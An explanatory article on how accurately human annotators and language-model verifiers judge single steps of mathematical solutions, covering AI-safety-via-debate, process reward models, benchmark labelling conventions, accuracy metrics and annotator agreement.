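# How accurately humans and language models judge single reasoning steps

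## Single-step judgments and how their accuracy is measured

A single-step judgment is a verdict on one step of a written argument, such as a line of algebra or a sentence in a proof. These judgments matter for supervising AI systems because a capable system can produce an argument too long or too difficult for anyone available to check as a whole. Several proposals for supervising such systems assume that a person can still check one step. Researchers can test that assumption by counting how often people, or language models doing the same job, misjudge a step. Most of these counts come from mathematics, where people and models have labelled the steps of written solutions and proofs.

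This assumption is clearest in the proposal known as debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. In an example about prime numbers, one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are up to some huge number and how many there are up to half of it. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves must be false too, and her opponent, Bob, points to the half he disputes. Alice splits that half again, Bob chooses again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about twenty rounds. The judge adds and subtracts along the way and tests one number for primality at the end, but never counts the primes. *Avoiding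 Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to ordinary work, in which one system writes a large change to a body of software and another attacks it. The dispute narrows from the whole change to one function, then to one call to a library, then to which version of the library the production system runs. The outcome then depends on the judge's ruling on that one question, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

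Process supervision requires many judgments of single steps, because developers give a model feedback on each step of its reasoning. Under outcome supervision, they train or grade the model by its final answer only, which can miss errors in the reasoning. In *ProcessBench*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), mathematicians read model-written solutions to Olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection and found a wrong step in 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems, and released about 800,000 of these labels as a dataset, PRM800K. They used the labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution for correctness. When the PRM chose among many attempted solutions to each test problem,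 its choices reached the right answer on 78.2% of the problems, more than those of a reward model trained on final answers. A PRM of this kind learns what a correct step looks like from the labels, so errors in the labels can become errors in the PRM.

Labelled steps also give fairly direct evidence about a debate judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) scores the judge's final choice of answer to test whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal of correctness than the answer alone or a consultant arguing without an opponent. That score depends on the debaters' skill as well as the judge's, whereas step labels involve no debaters. Labelling still differs from debate in one large way, because someone labelling the sixth step of a solution has normally read the first five.

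### One solution, two tasks

Lightman and colleagues illustrate their labelling interface with a school problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The solver must find the numerator, which is 14. In the solution below, lines 1 to 5 follow their example, and lines 6 to 8 are hypothetical, added to include a mistake.

1. Call the numerator x.
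2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 14.
6. So x = −14.
7. The denominator is 3(−14) − 7 = −49.
8. The numerator is −14.

Line 6 is wrong. Subtracting 6x from both sides of line 5 leaves −x = −14, and the solver has dropped a minus sign.

Each line here is a step, meaning a segment of the solution that receives its own label. Researchers must choose where one step ends and the next begins, because mathematics doesn't determine it. Lightman and colleagues trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on a new line. Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve models, some of which wrote in fragments and others in long paragraphs, so before labelling they had one of the twelve, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, redraw the paragraph breaks in all the solutions. The choice affects every figure quoted per step. If lines 4 to 6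 formed a single paragraph, the same solution would have one wrong step in six instead of one in eight.

A verifier, which may be a person or a model, can do either of two tasks on this solution. In the first-error task, it identifies the earliest wrong step or reports that there is none. The correct answer here is line 6. ProcessBench, a test set of 3,400 solutions, uses this task but counts steps from 0, so the correct output would be 5. An output of −1 means the solution has no errors. In the every-step task, the verifier judges each line separately. Lines 1 to 5 are right and line 6 is wrong, but line 7 is ambiguous because its arithmetic is sound but the denominator is not −49. Zheng and colleagues cite this kind of ambiguity as their reason for ignoring everything after the first error, and Lightman and colleagues also stopped labelling there. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues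 (2025) counted any step that derives from an earlier mistake as wrong, which let them label all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-style problems. A dataset's rules for what makes a step wrong are its labelling convention.

Two kinds of model do these jobs: PRMs and prompted critics. A PRM reads the solution and gives each step a score, typically the probability that the step is correct. Its users choose a threshold and flag steps that score below it as wrong. For example, if lines 1 to 5 score 0.9 or more and line 6 scores 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 marks line 6 as the first error. Raising the threshold can add flags but never remove them, and the added flags can fall on correct steps as well as wrong ones, so a PRM's accuracy figures depend partly on the threshold. A prompted critic is a general language model that is given the solution and instructed to check it and name the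 wrong steps. It usually writes out its reasoning first. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats that reasoning as a chain of its own, in which each part examines one step of the solution.

### Acceptance, detection and false alarms

A verifier can reject a correct step or accept a wrong one, so two rates are needed to describe its accuracy. The acceptance rate is the share of correct steps it accepts, and the detection rate is the share of wrong steps it flags.

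If a verifier with an acceptance rate of 95% and a detection rate of 80% judges 1,000 steps, of which 50 are wrong, its verdicts will on average be as follows.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 902.5 | 47.5 | 950 |
| Wrong steps | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| All steps | 912.5 | 87.5 | 1,000 |

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 steps, 50 of which are wrong, and flags 80% of the wrong steps and 5% of the correct ones. It catches 40 errors and raises 47.5 false alarms. With "wrong step" as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, which is 40/87.5, or about 46%. Recall is another name for the detection rate, 80%. More than half of the alarms are false, even though the verifier accepts 95% of correct steps, because correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. The verifier is still useful, because someone who rechecked only the flagged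 steps would look at fewer than 90 steps instead of 1,000 and would find 80% of the errors. About 1.1% of the accepted steps are wrong, compared with 5% of all steps.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is (902.5 + 40)/1,000, or 94.25%. A verifier that accepts every step without reading it would score 95%. It scores higher because accuracy weights the two rates by how common each kind of step is, and with 5% of steps wrong, the detection rate gets only a twentieth of the weight. Accepting every step lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points because no errors are detected, but raises it by 4.75 points because no correct steps are rejected.

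Two common measures give the rates equal weight. Balanced accuracy is their ordinary mean, (95 + 80)/2 = 87.5%. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, (2 × 95 × 80)/(95 + 80) = 86.9%, which stays close to the lower rate when the two are far apart. A verifier that accepts everything has rates of 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and its balanced F1 is zero. GPT-4.1 comes close to this in *Hard2Verify*, where Pandit and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 56.2 and a balanced F1 of 24.7 on the every-step task. These scores imply rates of about 98% and 14%, and the 14% must be the detection rate because their weaker verifiers accepted almost everything. For GPT-5 they report 86.5 and 85.8, close to the figures of the verifier in the table. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses a similar penalty in training. When a proof contains an error, the reward is the product of the two rates within that proof,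 so a model that accepts every step gets a reward of zero.

Balanced scores can also mislead, because they do not change when the two rates are swapped. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct steps and flags 95% of wrong ones also has a balanced accuracy of 87.5% and a balanced F1 of 86.9%. On the same 1,000 steps, it would catch 47.5 errors and raise 190 false alarms, for a precision of 20%. Whether this is better than catching 40 errors with 47.5 false alarms depends on how harmful missed errors are compared with false alarms, so the two rates are worth reporting separately.

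Precision has a different weakness, because it changes with the share of wrong steps in the test. In *Hard2Verify*, 780 of the 1,860 steps are wrong, partly because of the strict convention. With its rates unchanged, the verifier in the table would catch 624 of these errors and raise 54 false alarms, which would increase its precision from 46% to 92%. PRM800K has an intermediate share of wrong steps, with 73.1% of its labelled steps correct, after Lightman and colleagues sought out convincing solutions with wrong answers. A precision figure from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to precision on another unless the reader knows the share of wrong steps in each. By definition, the two rates do not depend on this share, but they do depend on how subtle the errors are. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check one another's solutions, and all three caught errors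 more easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three.

Because most steps are correct, agreement between people is also inflated by chance. Two labelers who each accepted 95% of steps at random would agree on about 90.5% of them. Studies of human labels therefore often report Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

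### Which class is positive

The meaning of "true positive", "precision" and "recall" depends on which class is treated as positive, and papers on step checking differ. Pandit and colleagues treat "correct" as positive, so their true positive rate is the acceptance rate and their true negative rate is the detection rate. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) evaluates verifiers on the same *Hard2Verify* steps but reports precision and recall for finding wrong steps, so "wrong" is the positive class. A recall of 80% in that paper corresponds to a true negative rate of 80% in the paper by Pandit and colleagues, which introduced the data.

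The term F1 is more confusing because papers use it for different quantities. In most of machine learning it means the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the positive class. For the verifier in the table, ordinary F1 is 58% with "wrong" as the positive class and 97% with "correct" as the positive class. The verifier that accepts everything scores slightly higher on the "correct" version, at 97.4%. Zheng and colleagues use F1 to mean the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracies on flawed and on flawless solutions. Pandit and colleagues renamed that quantity balanced F1 to avoid confusion. *MPBench* (2025), a test of error-finding in problems that combine text and images, uses a weighted sum of ordinary F1 and a "negative F1". It attributes the negative F1 to *ProcessBench*, which instead defines F1 as the harmonic mean of two accuracies.

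### Scores on the first-error task

First-error results are scored by whole solution, though readers can easily mistake them for per-step accuracies. On a flawless solution, the verifier gets credit only if it accepts every step. On a flawed one, it must accept every step before the error and then flag the erroneous step. Suppose the verifier with rates of 95% and 80% judges eight-line solutions like the one above, and its mistakes are independent from step to step, which may not be true of real mistakes. It would accept a flawless solution 66% of the time (0.95 to the eighth power) and correctly identify line 6 in the flawed solution 62% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power, times 0.8). The harmonic mean of those figures is 64%, while the verifier's balanced F1 per step is 87%.

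Part of the loss comes from verifiers placing the mistake at the wrong step. A verifier that reports the mistake in step 7 instead of step 6 gets no credit, even though it recognised that the solution was wrong. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* classes these cases separately as "inaccurate step identification". In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 86.5 when Pandit and colleagues scored each step, 89.7 when they checked only whether its step verdicts implied the right verdict on the whole solution, and 70.6 on the first-error task. The wording of the request accounts for some of the gap. When they took the first error from GPT-5's step-by-step verdicts instead of asking for it directly, its score rose to 76.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more, from 52.5 to 66.1, but some weaker models scored lower in balanced F1.

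Random guessing also scores differently on the two tasks. Pandit and colleagues take 50 as a random guesser's score, including on the first-error task. That baseline suits a yes-or-no verdict, but in the first-error task an eight-line solution allows nine answers, counting "no error", so a verifier choosing at random would be right about 11% of the time. A first-error score somewhat below 50 can therefore reflect real skill at locating mistakes.

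A very low balanced F1 on this task can come from failing to locate errors or from rejecting flawless solutions, so the two underlying figures are useful here too. On the Omni-MATH part of *ProcessBench*, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed 98.3% of flawless solutions but located the error in only 0.9% of flawed ones, giving an F1 of 1.8. On the part drawn from another Olympiad collection, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 32.4% of the errors but passed only 1.5% of the flawless solutions, giving an F1 of 2.8.

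*LeanPRM* reports "exact step-label accuracy", the share of proofs in which the verifier labels every step correctly. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged between 71.7% and 80.3%. *LeanPRM* counts every step after an error as wrong, so the position of the first error determines the correct label of every step. Despite the measure's name, these percentages should therefore be compared with first-error scores such as GPT-5's 70.6, which comes from a different set of proofs, rather than with GPT-5's per-step score of 86.5.

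## What counts as a correct step

Researchers score a verifier by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, but the teams that made those labels followed different rules. Suppose the solver of the fraction problem had written "So x = 14" right after "Call the numerator x". One annotator may accept the step because it is true, while another may reject it because nothing supports it. A verifier trained on the first annotator's labels will then appear to make mistakes when researchers grade it against the second's. Part of a measured error rate can therefore come from annotators' disagreement about what counts as correct.

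### Rules for human annotators

Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school problems. They had annotators mark the first significant error in a solution. Under this rule, minor slips do not count.

Lightman and colleagues had labelers rate each step as positive, negative or neutral. Positive means correct and reasonable, negative means incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral is for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In an example that OpenAI published with the PRM800K data, a model tries to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The labeler rated its first step neutral because it only restates the goal, which is not incorrect but makes no progress. The model wrote in its third step that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴, and the labeler rated that step negative, since the product is 320,000.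 Anyone who uses the data can later treat neutral labels as positive or as negative, and that choice changes which judgments count as mistakes.

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues listed four kinds of error. Mathematical errors are wrong calculations or misapplied formulas, logical errors are invalid deductions or unwarranted assumptions, and conceptual errors are misunderstandings of the problem or of a mathematical idea. Completeness errors are missing conditions, constraints or justifications that affect the validity of the solution. If a step were just "So x = 14", an annotator would have to decide whether the missing justification affects the solution's validity. Zheng and colleagues also encouraged annotators to go beyond the list and use their own expertise.

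The rules for *Hard2Verify* are stricter. Pandit and colleagues told annotators that every conclusion must follow from the problem and from earlier correct steps, and that an unfounded leap makes a step wrong. When a step used a theorem, annotators had to confirm that its assumptions held and that the solver had stated and applied its conclusion properly. If a solver wrote that a second case "follows by a similar argument", they had to check that the argument also worked for that case. When a solver forgot a case, no line of text contained the mistake, so annotators marked the step that stated the incomplete result or, if the whole proof missed a case, its last step.

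The models in that study had shorter instructions than the annotators. They were told to reject a step if its content was incorrect, if it was inconsistent with the problem or earlier steps, or if it built on an earlier error. The prompt did not mention missing cases or missing justification, so a model could follow it, accept a true but unsupported step, and be marked wrong. Pandit and colleagues found that Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, repeatedly accepted partial or under-justified claims. In one of their examples, however, the solution drew a general conclusion from a proof for a single input, which is a logical error under either set of instructions. The difference in instructions could explain some of the missed errors, but not all of them.

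### Where one step ends

Datasets also differ in how they divide solutions into steps. Zheng and colleagues had a language model redraw the paragraph breaks so that each step would be logically complete. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the researchers dropped any whose final answer had changed. Pandit and colleagues asked the solving models to mark their own steps, and filtered out responses with only a few long, dense steps. In *LeanPRM*, each step corresponds to one command in a formal proof, so "Fix an arbitrary bound N" is a step of its own.

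The resulting steps differ in size. Solutions average between 5 and 9 steps in the four parts of *ProcessBench*, about 9 in *Hard2Verify* and about 14 in *LeanPRM*. When steps are smaller, more of them are trivial and easy to accept. Where a solution is split can also affect whether a step seems justified. Mathematicians often state a claim and then prove it, and if the split falls between the two, the claim becomes a step with no support.

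### Steps after the first error

It can be unclear whether a step after an error counts as correct, as with line 7 of the fraction solution. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a solution gives x = 2 when the true value is 3. If the next step is x² = 4, it follows from x = 2 but is false in the original problem.

Another reason Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first error was that they were comparing process supervision with outcome supervision, and labels on later steps would have given process supervision even more of an information advantage. Stopping there also kept the labelling effort similar for the two methods, because a person who can't just check the final answer has to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

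Under the strict rule of Pandit and colleagues, the step x² = 4 is wrong. But some later steps don't depend on the error. If a proof treats two cases separately and the first contains a mistake, the second may still be sound. Under the *Hard2Verify* rule, the steps of the second case can count as correct, while *LeanPRM* labels every step after the first error as wrong.

The table sets out how each convention treats four kinds of step.

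| Kind of step | PRM800K | *ProcessBench* | *Hard2Verify* | *LeanPRM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but unjustified | Negative if unreasonable | Wrong if the gap affects validity | Wrong | Wrong |
| Valid but makes no progress | Neutral | Right | Right | Right |
| Valid deduction from an earlier error | No label | No label | Wrong | Wrong |
| Valid step that does not depend on an earlier error | No label | No label | Right | Wrong |

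These differences affect how researchers can reuse a test. PRMBench contains solutions into which a language model inserted errors, and its standard score treats only the erroneous steps as wrong. *LeanPRM* instructed every model to reject all steps after an error, so the standard score would have penalised models for following this instruction. It instead scored models only on where they located the first error.

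### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so several teams have replaced them with labels that a computer can derive from final answers. This method, called Monte Carlo labelling, requires a problem with a known answer.

1. Take a written solution and cut it off after a given step.
2. Have a language model continue from that point to a final answer, and repeat this many times.
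3. Compare each final answer with the known one.
4. Give the step a score equal to the share of continuations that reached the right answer.
5. Do the same for every other step.

If N continuations produce the answers a₁ to a_N, and φ(a) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is (φ(a₁) + … + φ(a_N))/N. As N grows, the score approaches the probability that this model will reach the right answer from this point. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2024) treats this probability as the value of a partial solution, which in reinforcement learning means the reward an agent can expect from its current position.

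The fraction problem shows how a step's score can differ from its validity. Suppose a model generates ten continuations from line 5, 5x = 6x − 14, and nine reach 14, so line 5 scores 0.9. The model then generates ten from line 6, the false x = −14. Seven keep the error, while three check the value, find that −14/−49 is 2/7 and not 2/5, and correct the mistake. Line 6 therefore scores 0.3, and a developer who accepted any step with at least one success would label it correct. The unsupported "So x = 14" would score even higher, because nearly every continuation from it would end in 14.

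Valid steps can also get low scores. A model may state a true lemma in an Olympiad problem but be too weak to finish the proof from it, so every continuation fails and the lemma scores zero. The same lemma with the same justification might score high under a stronger model that can finish the proof. Monte Carlo labels thus measure whether a given model can still reach the answer. Pandit and colleagues make this complaint about PRMs in general, but it applies to those trained on Monte Carlo labels, not to the PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained on human judgments of the steps themselves.

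The difference matters when developers combine step scores into one score for a solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, which is how Lightman and colleagues used it. Multiplying Monte Carlo scores penalises longer solutions. A valid solution that scores 0.8 at every step gets 0.41 with four steps and 0.17 with eight. Feng and colleagues compared ways of combining scores on grade-school and competition problems. The product consistently did poorly with scores that estimate the chance of reaching the answer, but it came close to the best method with a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K.

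### Right answers from wrong steps

Feng and colleagues observed that earlier work had not formally defined a correct step, and proposed a definition based on two axioms: a solution's final answer is right if every step is correct, and wrong if any step is incorrect. They concluded that a step is correct exactly when the model could continue the solution from that step to the right answer. In their notation, the label for step t is 1 if σ(x₁:ₜ) > 0 and 0 otherwise, where x₁:ₜ is the solution through step t and σ is the model's distribution over solutions, restricted to those with right answers.

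Half of this conclusion follows from the second axiom, which rules out any incorrect step in a partial solution that can lead to a right answer. The other half requires an assumption outside the axioms, that the model can always reach the right answer from a correct partial solution, because otherwise the model might fail every time it continues from a correct step. Under this assumption, a step is correct exactly when its true Monte Carlo score is above zero, so the definition equates a valid step with one from which the answer is still reachable.

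The second axiom implies that a solution with a right answer never contains a wrong step. The Omni-MATH result from *ProcessBench* contradicts this. The table also covers the other three problem sets.

| Source of the problems | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
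| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad level) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The axiom roughly holds for grade-school problems but fails badly at Olympiad level. The share rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the rest. These were open models from the Qwen and Llama families available in 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. The percentages also depend on the labelling convention, which counts completeness errors. Zheng and colleagues did not require annotators to record the type of each error, so one cannot tell from the figures how many of the 259 flawed Omni-MATH solutions contain a false statement and how many have only a serious gap.

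The first axiom holds more often. In fewer than 1% of cases, annotators found no error in a solution whose final answer was wrong. Zheng and colleagues discarded those solutions, so the first axiom always holds in the published test set.

A solver can break the second axiom in ordinary ways by reaching a right answer despite a wrong step. The solver might make a false remark and never use it, or make two errors that cancel out. Even a careful solver might write x = −14, check it and correct it to 14. The definition may do little harm when used to estimate whether final answers are right, as Feng and colleagues intended, but it does not describe what human annotators mark as wrong.

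### Labels from a proof checker

Monte Carlo labelling doesn't work for proofs, because a proof has no final answer to compare. *LeanPRM*, from October 2026, takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The researchers collected about 17,800 existing theorem statements in Lean. For each one, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5 in most cases) wrote a proof in numbered steps, pairing every sentence of ordinary mathematical prose with the Lean command that carries it out. The model got one attempt and saw no output from Lean. It was never asked to make mistakes, so the proofs contain only errors it made while trying to write a correct proof.

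Lean then checked the formal proof. If the proof passed and a second model call confirmed that the prose and formal proof matched, every step got the label "correct". If Lean rejected a command, the second call classified the fault as mathematical or as a coding fault only. It could repair a coding fault once, without changing the mathematics. For a mathematical fault, the first failing step and all later steps got the label "incorrect". After filtering, the dataset held 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, and 4,264 proofs contained an error.

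In one of these proofs, the theorem says that above any bound N there is a whole number n that divides the sum of the k-th powers of its divisors. The model fixed N, proposed n = 1, split the task into two parts, tried to show that 1 is greater than N, and finally noted that 1 divides 1. Lean accepted the first three steps and rejected the fourth. The proof could not succeed once the model proposed n = 1, and a labeler for PRM800K might have called that step unreasonable, but Lean had no grounds to reject it. The fifth step is true and does not rely on the fourth, but it was labeled "incorrect" because it came after the rejected step.

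A sound step can also fail because of its translation. In a proof that 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1 whenever d divides n, the model correctly used the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m. But the Lean command named the corresponding library result in a form that the installed version did not accept. The step failed, and the rest of the valid proof failed with it under the rule for later steps.

To find out how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 audit samples of the data without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of 52 proofs that the procedure had labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. A second audit covered individual rejected steps, 30 for each type of error. For each error type that concerned the formalisation, such as a misapplied library theorem, Opus 5 judged 23 to 28 of the 30 steps sound. The researchers removed all proofs with errors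 of these types.

Some steps in the remaining error types also appeared to be mislabeled. Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two largest types, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds. *LeanPRM* attributes this mostly to translation failures that the second model call had mistaken for mathematical errors. These two types made up about half of the flawed proofs that the researchers kept, so a substantial minority of the "incorrect" labels may begin at a sound step. However, Opus 5 is itself a model and may have overlooked real errors.

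Despite this noise, the labels were useful for training. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on either *LeanPRM* or PRM800K for the same number of updates. They tested the resulting models on 200 of their own held-out proofs (LeanPRM-Bench) and four outside test sets, including IMO-GradingBench, a collection of human-graded Olympiad proofs.

| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
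|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 74.3 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 43.3 | 83.0 |
| Trained on *LeanPRM* | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 47.4 | 74.9 |
| Four commercial models | 71.7–80.3 | 81.0–86.0 | 80.7–85.4 | 47.1–48.6 | 79.8–84.9 |

The columns use different measures, so their scores are not comparable. LeanPRM-Bench scores the share of proofs with every label right, Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench use balanced accuracy on whole solutions, PRMBench uses first-error accuracy, and ProcessBench uses its own F1. The *LeanPRM* verifier beat the PRM800K verifier on four of the five tests. The comparison does not isolate the quality of the labels, because *LeanPRM* consists of proofs and PRM800K of short solutions with final answers. Separating the effect of label quality from that of solution type would require training on the same proofs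 with labels from another source, which the researchers did not do.

Convention also affects the scores on LeanPRM-Bench. All four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of its 200 proofs. One of these proofs derives an inequality over many steps but stops before its conclusion, with step 19, "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i". This definition contains no mistake, but its reference label is "incorrect" because the procedure assigns the fault in an unfinished proof to its last step, much as Pandit and colleagues do for a missing case. The prompt did not include this rule, and the models accepted all 19 steps.

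ProcessBench is the one test on which the PRM800K verifier won, by about 8 points. *LeanPRM* offers two reasons. The solutions in ProcessBench resemble those in PRM800K, and ProcessBench and *LeanPRM* have different conventions for what counts as an error. A verifier trained on *LeanPRM* learns to reject the first unjustified step, whereas Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only if it affects validity. The verifier should therefore tend to flag ProcessBench solutions too early. *LeanPRM* reports that the number of flags placed before the reference error rose from 158 to 236 to 379 across three checkpoints of a separate, longer training run. The rise fits the explanation based on conventions, but only the last two checkpoints share training data, and a verifier that had become too quick to reject steps in general would produce the same pattern. The researchers suspect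 that the difference in conventions accounts for most of the gap but have not tested this. They suggest auditing the early flags to see how many fall on steps that lack a justification.

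## How accurately paid annotators label steps

Annotators who follow the same labelling convention can still disagree or be wrong. Agreement is how often they give the same label, and accuracy is how often they give the right one. If three annotators all overlook the dropped minus sign in line 6 of the fraction solution, they agree on that step but are all wrong. Researchers can measure agreement whenever two people label the same solution, but to measure accuracy they need labels they already know to be right. For hard problems, those labels usually come from other annotators, so most of the published figures for people describe agreement.

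### Screening and quality control

Lightman and colleagues collected the PRM800K labels in two phases. In the first, which produced about 5% of the data, labelers rated several alternative versions of each step and could write their own if every version was bad. This was slow because many of the alternatives were repetitive and labelers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. In the second phase, labelers rated complete solutions that the model had already written.

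The complete collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Before training, the researchers removed the labels used for quality control and those from tasks that a labeler could not complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labelers could give up on a solution or flag a step they did not know how to label, though they rarely flagged one. The researchers do not say how much of the removed quarter came from unfinished tasks, so it is unclear how often labelers got stuck.

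Before the second phase, every labeler took a 30-question screening test. For each question, the researchers had marked the steps that a labeler could reasonably call incorrect, and they admitted only labelers who agreed with these reference labels at least 75% of the time. The second phase ran in ten rounds. In each round, the researchers mixed 10 to 20 more problems with reference labels into the ordinary work, removed labelers whose quality had fallen too far, and used the results to prepare training material on common mistakes.

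The 75% entry threshold doesn't measure how accurately the labelers worked. Those who passed may have scored well above it, and the later checks and training may have improved their work. A 30-question test also lets some weaker labelers pass. If the researchers counted agreement by question, 23 matches out of 30 were enough. A labeler who matches the reference labels 65% of the time in the long run would reach 23 about one time in eight, while one with a long-run rate of 85% would fall short about 7% of the time.

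Lightman and colleagues do not report how often the admitted labelers matched the reference labels. However, the released data give each labeler an anonymous identifier and mark the screening and quality-control questions. Every labeler received these questions, so anyone can use the data to measure how often labelers agreed with one another on the same steps. Measuring their accuracy would also require the researchers' reference labels or a new set from experts.

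The researchers gave labelers the correct final answer to each problem because it can help them notice their own misunderstandings. Labelers did not see reference solutions, which would have made the job easier but might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem. They were instructed to rate a step negative if it contained a calculation that was hard to verify, so they did not have to work out whether a long, unexplained calculation was right.

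Because the researchers preferred convincing solutions with wrong answers, only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase ended in a right answer, compared with 85.1% in the first. A labeler who noticed this could expect a mistake in about seven of every eight solutions, and would have a reason to keep looking until they found one. But these mistakes were probably subtler than average, since the researchers' best PRM at the time had rated the solutions highly.

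Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, relied more on repeated checking. Their dataset contains 2,999 solutions to grade-school problems. Some solutions are written in code, and some are for reversed problems, where the solver gets the answer and must find a missing input. Candidate annotators read a manual, watched a demonstration video and labelled a small trial set, and the researchers recruited from them based on their trial results. Two annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed about whether it was correct or where the first error was, one of four supervisors reviewed it. The team then rechecked a random half of the labelled solutions, and the researchers themselves inspected about a tenth.

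The procedure automatically marked every solution with a wrong final answer as incorrect, so annotators only had to find the first error. When the final answer was right, they had to check the whole argument for a hidden mistake. Zeng and colleagues had everything labelled twice, so they could have calculated an agreement rate, but their account of quality control does not include one.

Checks like these make the finished labels more reliable than one annotator's work. If a supervisor corrects an annotator's mistake, the dataset records only the corrected label, so its accuracy, even if someone measured it, would reflect the whole procedure. This matters when comparing the labels with a debate judge, because many proposals for supervising AI systems depend on a single person's ruling.

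### Agreement among doctoral-level annotators

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who also had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. These annotators still struggled with the harder problems. They only had to find the first error in a written solution, but they told the researchers that they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem correctly. This reduced the speed and quality of their work. The researchers then gave them the reference solutions and final answers, but still told them to check every step.

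That feedback is some evidence that people cannot easily check a step of an argument they could not have produced. But it is self-reported, and the researchers did not publish a comparison of the annotators' labels before and after the change.

Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth, until three agreed. The researchers discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed, and discarded about 30% of solutions overall. The table shows how many annotators the remaining solutions needed.

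| Source of the problems | Agreed label | Solutions | Three of three agreed | Three of four | Three of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | No error | 193 | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K | Error | 207 | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| MATH | No error | 406 | 91.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| MATH | Error | 594 | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% |
| OlympiadBench | No error | 339 | 85.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| OlympiadBench | Error | 661 | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
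| Omni-MATH | No error | 241 | 80.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Error | 759 | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% |

Annotators agree less often on harder problems, and much less often on flawed solutions than on flawless ones. Part of the second difference comes from the task. Annotators agree on a flawless solution if they all report no error, as someone who overlooks every error also would, but to agree on a flawed one they must all choose the same step out of several. Some disagreements may therefore be between annotators who all knew that the solution was wrong but placed the first error at different steps. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many.

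The table also makes annotators look more consistent than they were, because it leaves out the discarded solutions. Across its eight rows, the first three annotators all agreed on about 66% of the solutions. They did not all agree on any solution that the researchers later discarded for lack of agreement. If nearly all of the discarded 30% were dropped for that reason, the first three agreed on only about 46% of everything they labelled.

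### Estimating one annotator's reliability

Zheng and colleagues do not estimate how often an individual annotator was right, but their figures allow a rough calculation, which is not part of their paper. Suppose every annotator has the same chance p of giving the right answer on every solution, independently of the others, and that annotators who are wrong never give the same wrong answer. Three annotators settle a solution if all of them are right, which has a probability of p³. It takes four if exactly one of the first three is wrong and the fourth is right, which can happen in three ways and has a probability of 3p³(1 − p). It takes five if exactly two of the first four are wrong and the fifth is right, which can happen in six ways and has a probability of 6p³(1 − p)². The shares settled after three, four and five annotators should therefore be in the ratio

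1 : 3(1 − p) : 6(1 − p)².

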